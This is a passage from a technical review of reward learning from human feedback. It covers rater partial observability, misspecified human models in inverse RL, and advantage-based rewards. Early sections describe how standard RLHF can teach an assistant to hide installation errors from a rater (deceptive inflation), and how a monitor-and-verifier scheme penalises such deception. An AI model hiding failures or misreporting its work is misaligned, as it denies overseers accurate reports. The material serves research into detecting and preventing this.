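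In the first case below, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a short log hides a failure. The rater therefore estimates the short log's return as −2, the average of 1 and −5. In the second case, CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that a short log hides a failure, so the estimate falls to −4.4.

| What the assistant does next | Case 1: true average | Case 1: how it looks | Case 2: true average | Case 2: how it looks |
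|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try openly, but standard learning teaches it to hide errors even though the rater is fairly suspicious. Hiding errors stops improving its ratings only when the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a short log hides a failure, because the log then looks worse than an open failure. When Lang and colleagues trained learners on simulated ratings, the learners switched behaviour at exactly the predicted threshold.

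In the second case, the assistant should stop, but it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an open failure at least shows that it isn't hiding anything. Changing how suspicious the rater is of short logs wouldn't fix this. Stopping always produces the ambiguous short log, while a hidden attempt produces it only after a failure and sometimes produces a visible success, so a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping.

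### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each history. The overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$. Each is zero if there is no such excess. Their averages over the behaviour of a policy $\pi$ are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, respectively.

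A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher overestimation error and looks better to the rater:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but is really worse:

$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

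Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, since it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. Trying openly in the second case is overjustification, because it removes an underestimation of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

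They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever standard learning picks a policy that isn't truly optimal, provided that each history always produces the same view and the truly optimal policy isn't also among the best-looking ones. The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The chosen policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so the left side must be larger for it, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. In the first case, hiding errors looks 1 point better but is 0.5 points worse, which accounts for the 1.5 points of extra overestimation.

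Neither definition requires the AI to intend or conceal anything. In a second task, an assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, which prints no message if the installation succeeds. If a rater who sees no message is 90% sure that NumPy was installed, an assistant that stops after Python gets most of the credit for installing NumPy. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at 5.5, so the assistant learns to stop after Python. This counts as deceptive inflation even though the assistant has hidden no errors.

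The same failures affect methods such as DPO that don't train a separate reward function, because they also treat ratings as judgements of the full behaviour. The failures would disappear if the rater knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. Someone who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would infer from a short log that the installation had failed. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic, and the rater would also have to keep up with a policy that changes during training.

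These examples are tiny and use simulated raters, but real people can be misled in similar ways. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models trained on human feedback led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

### What the learner can recover if it knows the beliefs

A learner that knows $B$ and $\beta$ can put $BG$ into the likelihood in place of $G$. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, a return function $\tilde G$ fits the ratings exactly when

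$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The kernel of $B$, written $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. $\Gamma$ is the operation that adds up state rewards into returns, so its image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains every return function that some set of state rewards could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between the two the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the learner can recover the true returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

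Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA task because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks both explanations are equally likely, adding 20 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtracting 20 from the reward for ordinary success leaves every rating unchanged. But a learner that infers these altered rewards will train the assistant to suppress errors, and more comparisons can't correct this mistake.

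The NumPy task has no ambiguity, even though one of its logs also has two explanations. Suppose the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the assistant stopped, which is worth 1, or that it installed NumPy, which is worth 6. The rater then values the silent log at 3.5. The learner can work out from other logs, such as those showing a failed installation, that stopping is worth 1. It can then infer from the 3.5 that a silent success is worth 6.

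Random errors in what the rater sees can do less harm than a consistent blind spot. Suppose two histories are equally common and each looks like the other 10% of the time. A rater who knows this will be 90% sure which history occurred, so the returns they expect after seeing each one will differ by 80% of the true difference. A learning algorithm given the rater's beliefs can scale the difference back up. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for raters who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and initially give every possible history some probability.

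They also tested learners in four versions of the installation tasks. The standard learner chose the wrong policy in all four, but a learner that knew the belief matrix chose the right one in three. In the fourth, it still hid errors because of the ambiguity. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the ratings in that version also fitted rewards that would have led to bad behaviour. The learners received the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities, so the test shows little about how much real feedback the method would need.

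Knowing the rater's beliefs doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which some return functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ignoring those beliefs would. A learner would need another way to choose among the functions that fit, or would have to act cautiously while unsure.

### When the learner is wrong about the beliefs

In practice, the learner would have to estimate $B$. Lang and colleagues prove that if the true $B$ leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in the estimate causes an error in the returns that is at most proportional to the error in $B$. But the multiplier can be large. In the NumPy task, if the rater gives silent success a probability of 50% and the learner assumes 60%, the learner infers that a silent success is worth about 5.2 instead of 6. If the rater's probability is 5%, assuming 6% causes the same error,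 and assuming 1% leads to a value of 26. The learner is therefore most sensitive to errors about possibilities that the rater considers unlikely. If the rater never considers silent success, the ratings contain no information about its value.

The theorem doesn't cover cases such as the CUDA task, where ambiguity remains even with the correct matrix.

Writing the matrix down is also difficult. The CUDA task has five logs and eight histories, so its matrix needs only 40 entries. A task with ten possible states at each of 20 steps could have $10^{20}$ histories, and each rater may have different beliefs about them. Nobody holds a separate probability for each history, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that affect the reward.

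### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. They assume that a person values behaviour by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. If $f_i(\vec s)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $b_i(\vec o)$ is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $w_i$ is how much the rater likes it, then

$$G(\vec s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(\vec s), \qquad \text{rating}(\vec o) = \sum_i w_i b_i(\vec o).$$

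The learner finds the weights from the ratings and the believed strengths, then applies those weights to the true strengths. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that raters can report these scores directly instead of making comparisons.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater reviews four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The rater believes none of the four has a flaw, so their scores don't reveal how much they dislike flaws. A learner could even conclude that flaws are good. Adding a fifth piece of code in which the rater does notice a flaw solves the problem, even though they still miss the earlier one.

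Suppose the code with the unnoticed flaw scores 2, and otherwise similar code with a noticed flaw scores −3. A learner that knows which flaw the rater missed infers that a flaw lowers the score by 5, and can correct the first score to −3. A learner that assumes the rater noticed both flaws averages the two scores and infers that a flaw lowers the score by only 2.5.

The general condition, called completeness, holds if the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the strengths the rater believed they saw in the examples. Raters can therefore make many mistakes, but for every feature that could matter, they must sometimes believe it is present.

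Prior knowledge about the rater can make up for missing examples. In another example, a hand presses a button in a two-by-two grid, and the rater sees the grid only from one side, so some mirror-image positions look identical. The ratings are therefore consistent with a rater who likes a press in one of these positions and dislikes it equally in the other. If the learner assumes that people don't care which way round the scene is, it can rule out such a rater, which removes the ambiguity.

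### Using a substitute for the rater's features

Nobody has a list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. They say one model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the other allows. If the substitute covers the true model and is complete, any weights that reproduce the ratings give the correct returns.

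A simple way to meet the first requirement is a linear translation from the substitute's features to the rater's. The translation must work for both the full behaviour and what the rater believes about each view. The learner doesn't need to find the translation, but it must exist and be exact. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate translations to future work. Adding features to the substitute makes coverage easier, but it can make completeness harder because the ratings then have to determine more weights.

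Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal activations of a large pretrained model. The learner would first give this model what the rater saw and fit a linear formula that predicts the ratings from the activations. It would then give the model the full record of the behaviour, apply the same formula to the new activations, and use the result as the return. They base this on research with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features people can interpret. That research suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in the activations, but it doesn't show that everything a rater cares about does.

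The hardest part is making the model miss what the rater misses. If the rater's view simply lacks some information, such as a suppressed error message, the same model can process both that view and the full record. The method then differs from ordinary RLHF only in that the reward model sees just the rater's view while it learns from the ratings. It would still need the earlier parts of that view because, as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes, a reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish situations that look the same now but have different histories.

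If the rater overlooks something in plain sight, such as a flaw in the code, a more capable model may notice it, and its activations would then misrepresent what the rater believed. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that the first two may fail, because a model can give the answers a person would give while representing the truth internally. An earlier version might make different mistakes than a person would.

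Lang and Forré proved the conditions above but ran no experiments. They recommend starting with simulated raters whose beliefs are known, so researchers can calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether the method behaves as predicted.

### Checking the record instead

Other researchers try to reduce the rater's mistakes instead of modelling them. *RLHS* (2025), for example, shows people simulated outcomes. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. They train a second AI, the monitor, to read the full record and point out deception. A third program, the verifier, checks the monitor's report. The monitor earns $c$ for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there is none,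 and $-c$ for a wrong report. The agent loses reward when the verifier confirms that the agent deceived the rater.

In the first CUDA case, hiding errors looks 1 point better than trying openly, and half the attempts fail, so a penalty of more than 2 for each hidden failure would remove the incentive to hide them. Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception, neither the agent nor the monitor does best by being dishonest. A correct report always earns at least $c$ more than a wrong one, so the verifier can't reverse their order if its average error on any report is less than $c/2$. The result therefore still holds for a verifier with errors this small, given a similar condition on the penalties.

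In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the strongest alternative. The rate of completing tasks without deception was 15.3% higher in a search task and 39.8% higher in a simulated online shop. The gains persisted when a less capable model monitored a stronger one. The alternatives were other training and monitoring methods, so the results don't show how the method compares with a belief model. The method needs a record that contains the evidence, and a monitor and verifier that can recognise it. If neither can spot the security flaw that the rater missed, the agent receives no penalty for it.

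## How large can the reward error be when an estimate is slightly wrong?

Lang and colleagues showed that a small error in a rater's assumed beliefs can cause a much larger error in the inferred returns. Errors in the learner's other inputs, such as optimal values, the discount factor and the probability of each next state, can also be amplified. How much these errors matter depends on whether we measure the error in the inferred reward values or the reward an agent loses by acting on them.

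At the fork, stopping is worth 1 and the good door is worth 2. A learner that infers $x = 10$ for the door is wrong by 8 but still goes on, so it loses nothing. If the door is worth 1.1 and the learner infers 0.9, it is wrong by only 0.2, but it stops and loses 0.1. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers but not the best behaviour.

### From values to rewards and back

Suppose the learner's estimate $\hat Q$ is within $\delta$ of $Q^*$ for every action in every state. The learner calculates the reward by rearranging the optimality equation:

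$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big].$$

The first term is wrong by at most $\delta$. So is the maximum, because changing every number in a list by at most $\delta$ can't change the largest by more than that. The two errors add up if they have opposite signs, so

$$|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)| \le (1+\gamma)\,\delta.$$

Suppose that every reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The total discounted reward for any policy is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Because this holds for every policy, the optimal values can't change by more than this. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), which approximates reward functions with a limited set of building blocks, bounds its value errors in the same way, by comparing the optimality equations for the true and approximate rewards.

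With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 in $Q$ can become an error of 0.199 in the reward and 19.9 in the optimal values. Suppose a robot travels back and forth between rooms A and B, and the learner's $Q$-values are 0.1 too high in A and 0.1 too low in B. The inferred reward is then 0.199 too high for leaving A and 0.199 too low for leaving B. While the robot alternates between the rooms, these errors nearly cancel, and the total from A is only 0.1 too high. If the door jams and the robot stays in A each time it tries to leave, it receives the inflated reward at every step, and the total is 19.9 too high. The loss from choosing the wrong plan can be twice as large, because the learner may undervalue the best plan by 19.9 and overvalue another by the same amount.

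The errors cancel in the original environment because the learner chose $\hat r$ so that $\hat Q$ would satisfy the optimality equation, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. Planning with $\hat r$ in that environment therefore gives back $\hat Q$, which is wrong by at most 0.1. If $\hat Q$ ranks the best action first in every state, the learner behaves optimally there, and testing its behaviour there won't reveal the bad reward. Otherwise, the learner may choose an action up to 0.2 worse than the best at each step, which can add up to a loss of 20 even if the environment doesn't change.

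*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that if people follow the maximum-entropy model, a learner can use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward and still calculate the correct difference in value between any two policies. The learner needs the true reward only if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, or if someone wants to interpret the reward.

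To recover the true reward, the paper's method needs some known facts about it, such as the reward for doing nothing. It then adds up the logarithms of the action probabilities over the future to get a Q-function, so an error in the logarithms can grow by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ before the learner calculates any reward. Rare actions are a particular problem, because mistaking a probability of 1% for 0.5% changes the logarithm by 0.69. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar analysis one step further, from errors in the estimated policy to the reward lost in a new environment.

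Current methods still calculate rewards from estimated values. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) subtracts $\gamma V(s')$ from $Q(s,a)$ and clips extreme results to keep training stable. Clipping limits very large errors but doesn't remove moderate ones like those in the robot example.

### Wrong models that still give the right behaviour

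These bounds assume that the learner's formula for behaviour is right and only its numbers are wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the formula is wrong too. In their setup, a learner with unlimited data assumes a behaviour model $f$, while the person follows a different model $g$. The learner sees the person's policy $g(r)$ and picks a reward function $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r) = g(r)$.

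They call $f$ robust to $g$ if every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to the true reward $r$. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Robustness also requires that the learner get an equivalent reward when its model is correct, and that it never see behaviour that is impossible under its model.

| What the learner assumes | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
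|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann choices | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often in every state | Wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong $\alpha$ only |

The Boltzmann model does well because it assigns the highest value to the most frequent action. If a person goes on 60% of the time and opens the good door 55% of the time, the learner infers that each is the best choice, whatever caused the mistakes. The person must take every action at least occasionally, though Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could do without this condition. Under maximum-entropy behaviour, the most frequent action isn't always the best, because the person may favour a worse action that leads to more options.

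A wrong $\beta$ is harmless in this analysis because it only rescales the learned reward. This holds only if the learner can rescale every reward, which it couldn't in the earlier table of estimates. Known rewards remove some ambiguity, but they also make it more important to get $\beta$ right.

### Discount factors and transition probabilities

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate guessed that if these inputs were nearly right, the learned reward would lead to similar behaviour. To check this, they needed a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. The ordinary distance between their values is unsuitable, because a reward function with very small values is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

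Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the difference between two reward functions with the STARC distance. It removes differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, scales both functions to the same size, and then compares them. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

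The 2024 results contradict the earlier guess. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee can keep the STARC distance below 0.5 for every possible reward function. The fork shows how this happens. Suppose the person discounts by 0.89 per step, while the learner assumes 0.9. The good door is worth 2, so going on is worth $0.89 \times 2 = 1.78$ to the person. One reward function that fits their behaviour gives −90.02 for going on, 102 for the good door and 100 for the other, because

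$$-90.02 + 0.9 \times 102 = 1.78.$$

The doors still differ by 2, so this reward also fits what the person does in the room. But with the person's real discount factor, going on is worth $-90.02 + 0.89 \times 102 = 0.76$, less than the 1 for stopping, so maximizing the learned reward wrongly leads to stopping.

Being wrong about transition probabilities causes the same problem. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On the slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1. A learner that is wrong about the floor can't tell which reward function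 the person has.

This example needs rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, but the problem can also arise when rewards depend only on the state and action. A learner can still move reward from one step to another, as in the −90 and 102 example, and the adjustment that leaves behaviour unchanged depends on the transition probabilities.

Skalse and Abate's longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that any behaviour model calculated from $Q^*$ has this weakness. The same reasoning applies to the regret model, because optimal advantages come from $Q^*$.

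Small errors in observed behaviour can also have large effects on the STARC distance. Suppose a person chooses between two doors at $\beta = 1$. If the left door is worth 0.02 more than the right one, they open it 50.5% of the time, and if it is worth 0.02 less, 49.5%. Misjudging the frequency by one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference and give a STARC distance of 1, even though opening the wrong door loses only 0.02 in reward. The STARC distance measures the loss relative to what is at stake, so reversing a weak preference gives the same distance as reversing a strong one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that tiny rewards are unlikely in practice, but they prove that fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can still nearly cancel and leave little difference between policies.

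### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more hopeful analysis in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward with parameters $\theta$ and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's policy $\pi$ and the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the learner would predict.

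The first result is that, if actions are continuous, then for any data set there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward, but whose parameters the model gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The data contain a single choice of 1, so the learner infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But when $\theta$ is almost 0, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never pick from it, so the KL divergence between their behavior and the model is tiny. Yet 1 is the most likely single choice for someone with $\theta$ near 0,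 and the learner's estimate is almost as wrong as it could be.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice, because the quirk has to match the observed data exactly. They rule it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. The likelihood then has a single peak, and they prove that

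$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta))\big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate and the average on the right covers the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters with which its model best predicts the person's behaviour. No model predicts that behaviour better than the true one, so the chosen parameters can improve on the true parameters by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance $d$ from the peak predict worse than those at the peak by at least $cd^2/2$. So $cd^2/2$ can't exceed the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

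The bound on the squared error grows linearly with the divergence, so the bound on the error grows with the square root of the divergence. Halving the bound on the error therefore requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

The bound also depends heavily on $c$. At the fork, with $\beta = 1$ and only $x$ unknown, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of going on. The curvature is 0.20 when the person goes on 73% of the time, but only 0.0475 when they do so 95% of the time. This raises $2/c$ from about 10 to 42, because someone who rarely errs reveals little about how much they prefer one option. The condition uses the smallest curvature over the range of parameters, so a few uninformative parameter values can weaken the guarantee.

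Some ordinary tasks violate the condition. In Hong and colleagues' example of a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The earlier trap example also violates it, because the likelihood has two peaks, at −2.4 and −0.54.

For a person with mistaken beliefs about the transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most

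$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total error in the probabilities that follow any action. They prove a similar bound for a wrong discount factor. Both are linear, but the multipliers can be enormous. With four actions, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of up to 800, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

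### Simulated and human demonstrators

Because these bounds are so loose, experiments are a better guide to how much harm ordinary biases do. Hong and colleagues first used three 8-by-4 grids in which 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. A distant goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint 1, and lava trapped the agent with a reward of 0. The learner was given everything except the goal's value, which it had to select from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4.

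Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went wrong, so they headed for the goal even when it was too dangerous. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed they had neither bias. As the biases grew, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences didn't cause large errors. In one grid, the reward error rose especially fast as beliefs about the moves became less accurate, but the divergence did too. How much a bias changed behaviour therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

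The pattern was similar in a version of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had stopped training too early.

To test this with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitated play. As the share of imitated play increased, the estimate of the pad's position improved, and no small error in the model caused a very bad estimate.

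This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had only one unknown number to find, and its human model improved by moving directly towards the policy that had produced the data. In practice, researchers don't have that policy to copy, and correcting one bias but not another could make the estimate worse.

### Why both sets of results can be true

The two groups assume different things about what the learner already knows. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and require a guarantee that holds for every one. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one set of parameters, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely single out one set, that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold.

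In the fork example, the size of the error depends on what the learner assumes about the rewards. Suppose it knows that stopping is worth 1 and the step is worth 0, and it sees only the choices at the fork. If it uses a discount factor of 0.9 instead of the person's 0.89, it solves $0.9x = 1.78$ and infers $x = 1.98$ instead of 2, an error of about 1%. If it can change every reward, the same data also fit a reward of −90.02 for the step and $x = 102$, which recommends the wrong action under the person's discount factor.

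Even a rough limit on the rewards can help. To reverse the decision at this fork, the learner must add more than 76 to the value of both doors and compensate by lowering the reward for going on. If the designer limits every reward to between −10 and 10, this discount error can't reverse the decision. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold for restricted sets of rewards. For instance, if only one transition can have a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal. But the true reward has to be in the restricted set, and the designer may not know whether it is.

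A theorem in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds how far a reward that explains the true behaviour can be from the nearest reward that explains the estimated behaviour. So when the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, some reward that fits the data is close to the true one. Skalse and Abate instead require every reward that fits the data to be close, because the learner might pick any of them.

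The same reasoning applies when the wrong input is an estimated value. If the learner's planner makes an error of at most $\delta$ in each action value under the true reward, the resulting KL divergence in a Boltzmann model is at most $\beta^2\delta^2/2$. By the bound from Hong and colleagues, the typical parameter error with plenty of data is then at most about $\beta\delta/\sqrt{c}$, which is proportional to $\delta$. With $\beta = 1$, $c = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.22. At the fork, undervaluing the room by 0.1 makes the estimate of $x$ too high by only 0.1.

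A small planning error therefore does limited harm if the likelihood has one clear peak. If some changes to the reward leave behaviour almost the same, even a small error can move the estimate a long way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the curvature of the optimal value to measure how strongly a person's behaviour responds to each change in the reward. In a single environment, the curvature is zero in some directions, and no number of demonstrations can reveal the reward along them. Moving reward between going on and the doors is a change in one of these directions. It makes $c$ zero, so the linear bound no longer applies.

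Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for the loss itself, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the person doesn't behave as the model assumes, for example because the learner has the wrong $\beta$, the loss grows by an amount proportional to how far the person falls short of the assumed behaviour. This holds across all the environments in which the learner can ask for demonstrations. In other environments, part of the error may remain no matter how much data the learner collects.

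## What goes wrong when a learned value or advantage is used as a reward?

Many learners assume that raters add up the rewards in a segment, but the delivery study suggests that people also consider what could happen after it. These learners fit a function to the raters' answers and treat it as the reward. If that function is the optimal advantage, the mistake can be almost harmless. If it contains the value of each state, the agent may forever pursue something that is only useful for reaching the goal, and never reach the goal itself.

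### Why an exact advantage is safe

The regret model is the partial-return model with the optimal advantage $A^*$ in place of the reward. So if raters follow the regret model, a learner that assumes partial return will learn an approximation of $A^*$ and use it as a reward.

Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact $A^*$ as the reward keeps the same optimal policies. If the highest reward in every state is zero, no policy can collect a positive total, and a policy that always takes a zero-reward action collects exactly zero. Every state therefore has an optimal value of zero, so an action's optimal value is just its own reward, and the best policy picks the action with the highest reward in each state. The optimal advantage is such a reward function, because it is zero for the best actions under the original reward and negative for the rest.

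At the fork, where the good door is worth 2, the advantages are −1 for stopping, 0 for going on, 0 for the good door and −2 for the worthless door.

| Course of action | Total true reward | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −1 |
| Go on, open the good door | 2 | 0 |
| Go on, open the worthless door | 0 | −2 |

Every total is 2 lower, so the order stays the same. The discount factor no longer matters, because the future is worth zero under any discount.

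Using an advantage as a reward can even make training easier, because the immediate reward shows the agent which action is best. Knox and colleagues trained agents in 100 random grids with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. The agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 error-free comparisons than from the true reward. But a program that picked the action with the highest learned advantage did better still, without any trial and error. Treating the advantage as a reward therefore adds an unnecessary training stage.

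### How small errors add up around a loop

A learned advantage is approximate, so its highest value in a state may not be zero. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the action with the highest advantage in each state, but it can ruin the behaviour of an agent that uses the advantage as a reward and maximises its total over time.

In the grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If all the segments are equally long, the constant-shift problem means that the learned advantages might instead be 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping towards the goal still looks best in every state. But when these advantages are used as rewards, an agent that steps away and back gets a total of $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$. It can repeat this forever, so it gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

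Knox and colleagues test for this by looking for the loop, a segment that starts and ends in the same state, with the highest total learned reward. If that total is positive, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards will avoid ending the task, because it can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop. If the total is negative, the agent will try to end the task, because continuing would accumulate unlimited negative reward. Either bias does harm when the best behaviour is the opposite.

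To check this, they compared using the learned advantage as a reward with simply picking the action with the highest learned advantage. They did 1,080 runs, covering 90 tiny grids with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and raters who either made errors or didn't. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the predicted method did better in 73 of those. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. A table in the paper reverses the predicted winners, apparently by mistake, since the paper's reasoning supports only the version given here.

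The idea came from studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones it was tested on, so the results are not independent evidence for it. This hardly weakens the reasoning, which is close to a proof, but the low number of failures may not carry over to larger tasks. The test requires the learned function, so a designer can't use it to predict the bias before learning that function. Knox and colleagues don't know what makes the best loop positive or negative, and they call the resulting bias arbitrary.

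### Two repairs

One way to remove the bias is to subtract the highest learned advantage in each state from the advantage of every action in that state, which makes the maximum zero. In 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because the raters may have followed partial return. If they did, the learner would have found the true rewards at the fork, which are 1 for stopping, 0 for going on, and 2 and 0 for the doors. The subtraction changes these to 0 for stopping, −1 for going on and 0 for the good door, so the agent wrongly stops.

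The other repair is the padding described earlier, which extends segments past the end of the task with zero-reward steps. Under the regret model, a rater is indifferent between three optimal steps and one optimal step followed by two padding steps. To match this, the learner must score optimal steps near zero too. The designer can use padding without committing to either model of the rater.

In 30 random grids, agents that used the learned advantage as a reward did poorly without these segments and much better with them. The segments also moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, especially with more data, but it did not reach zero, so some bias for or against ending the episode remained. Knox and colleagues conclude that assuming partial return is usually not ruinous once this problem is addressed, but they warn that this does not prove it is safe.

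### Language models as advantage learners

Developers who fine-tune chat models mostly treat each reply as a single step and use its learned score as a reward. But a conversation has many turns, and an agent should normally add up its rewards over all of them. Training each reply only for its own score is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero, which ignores rewards from later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that developers rarely explain this choice.

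The choice makes sense if raters judge replies by regret. The score is then an optimal advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation, and picking the highest-scoring reply is right under any discount factor. The training procedure is the same under both readings. The talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023) presented the regret reading as a hypothesis about why fine-tuning works so well.

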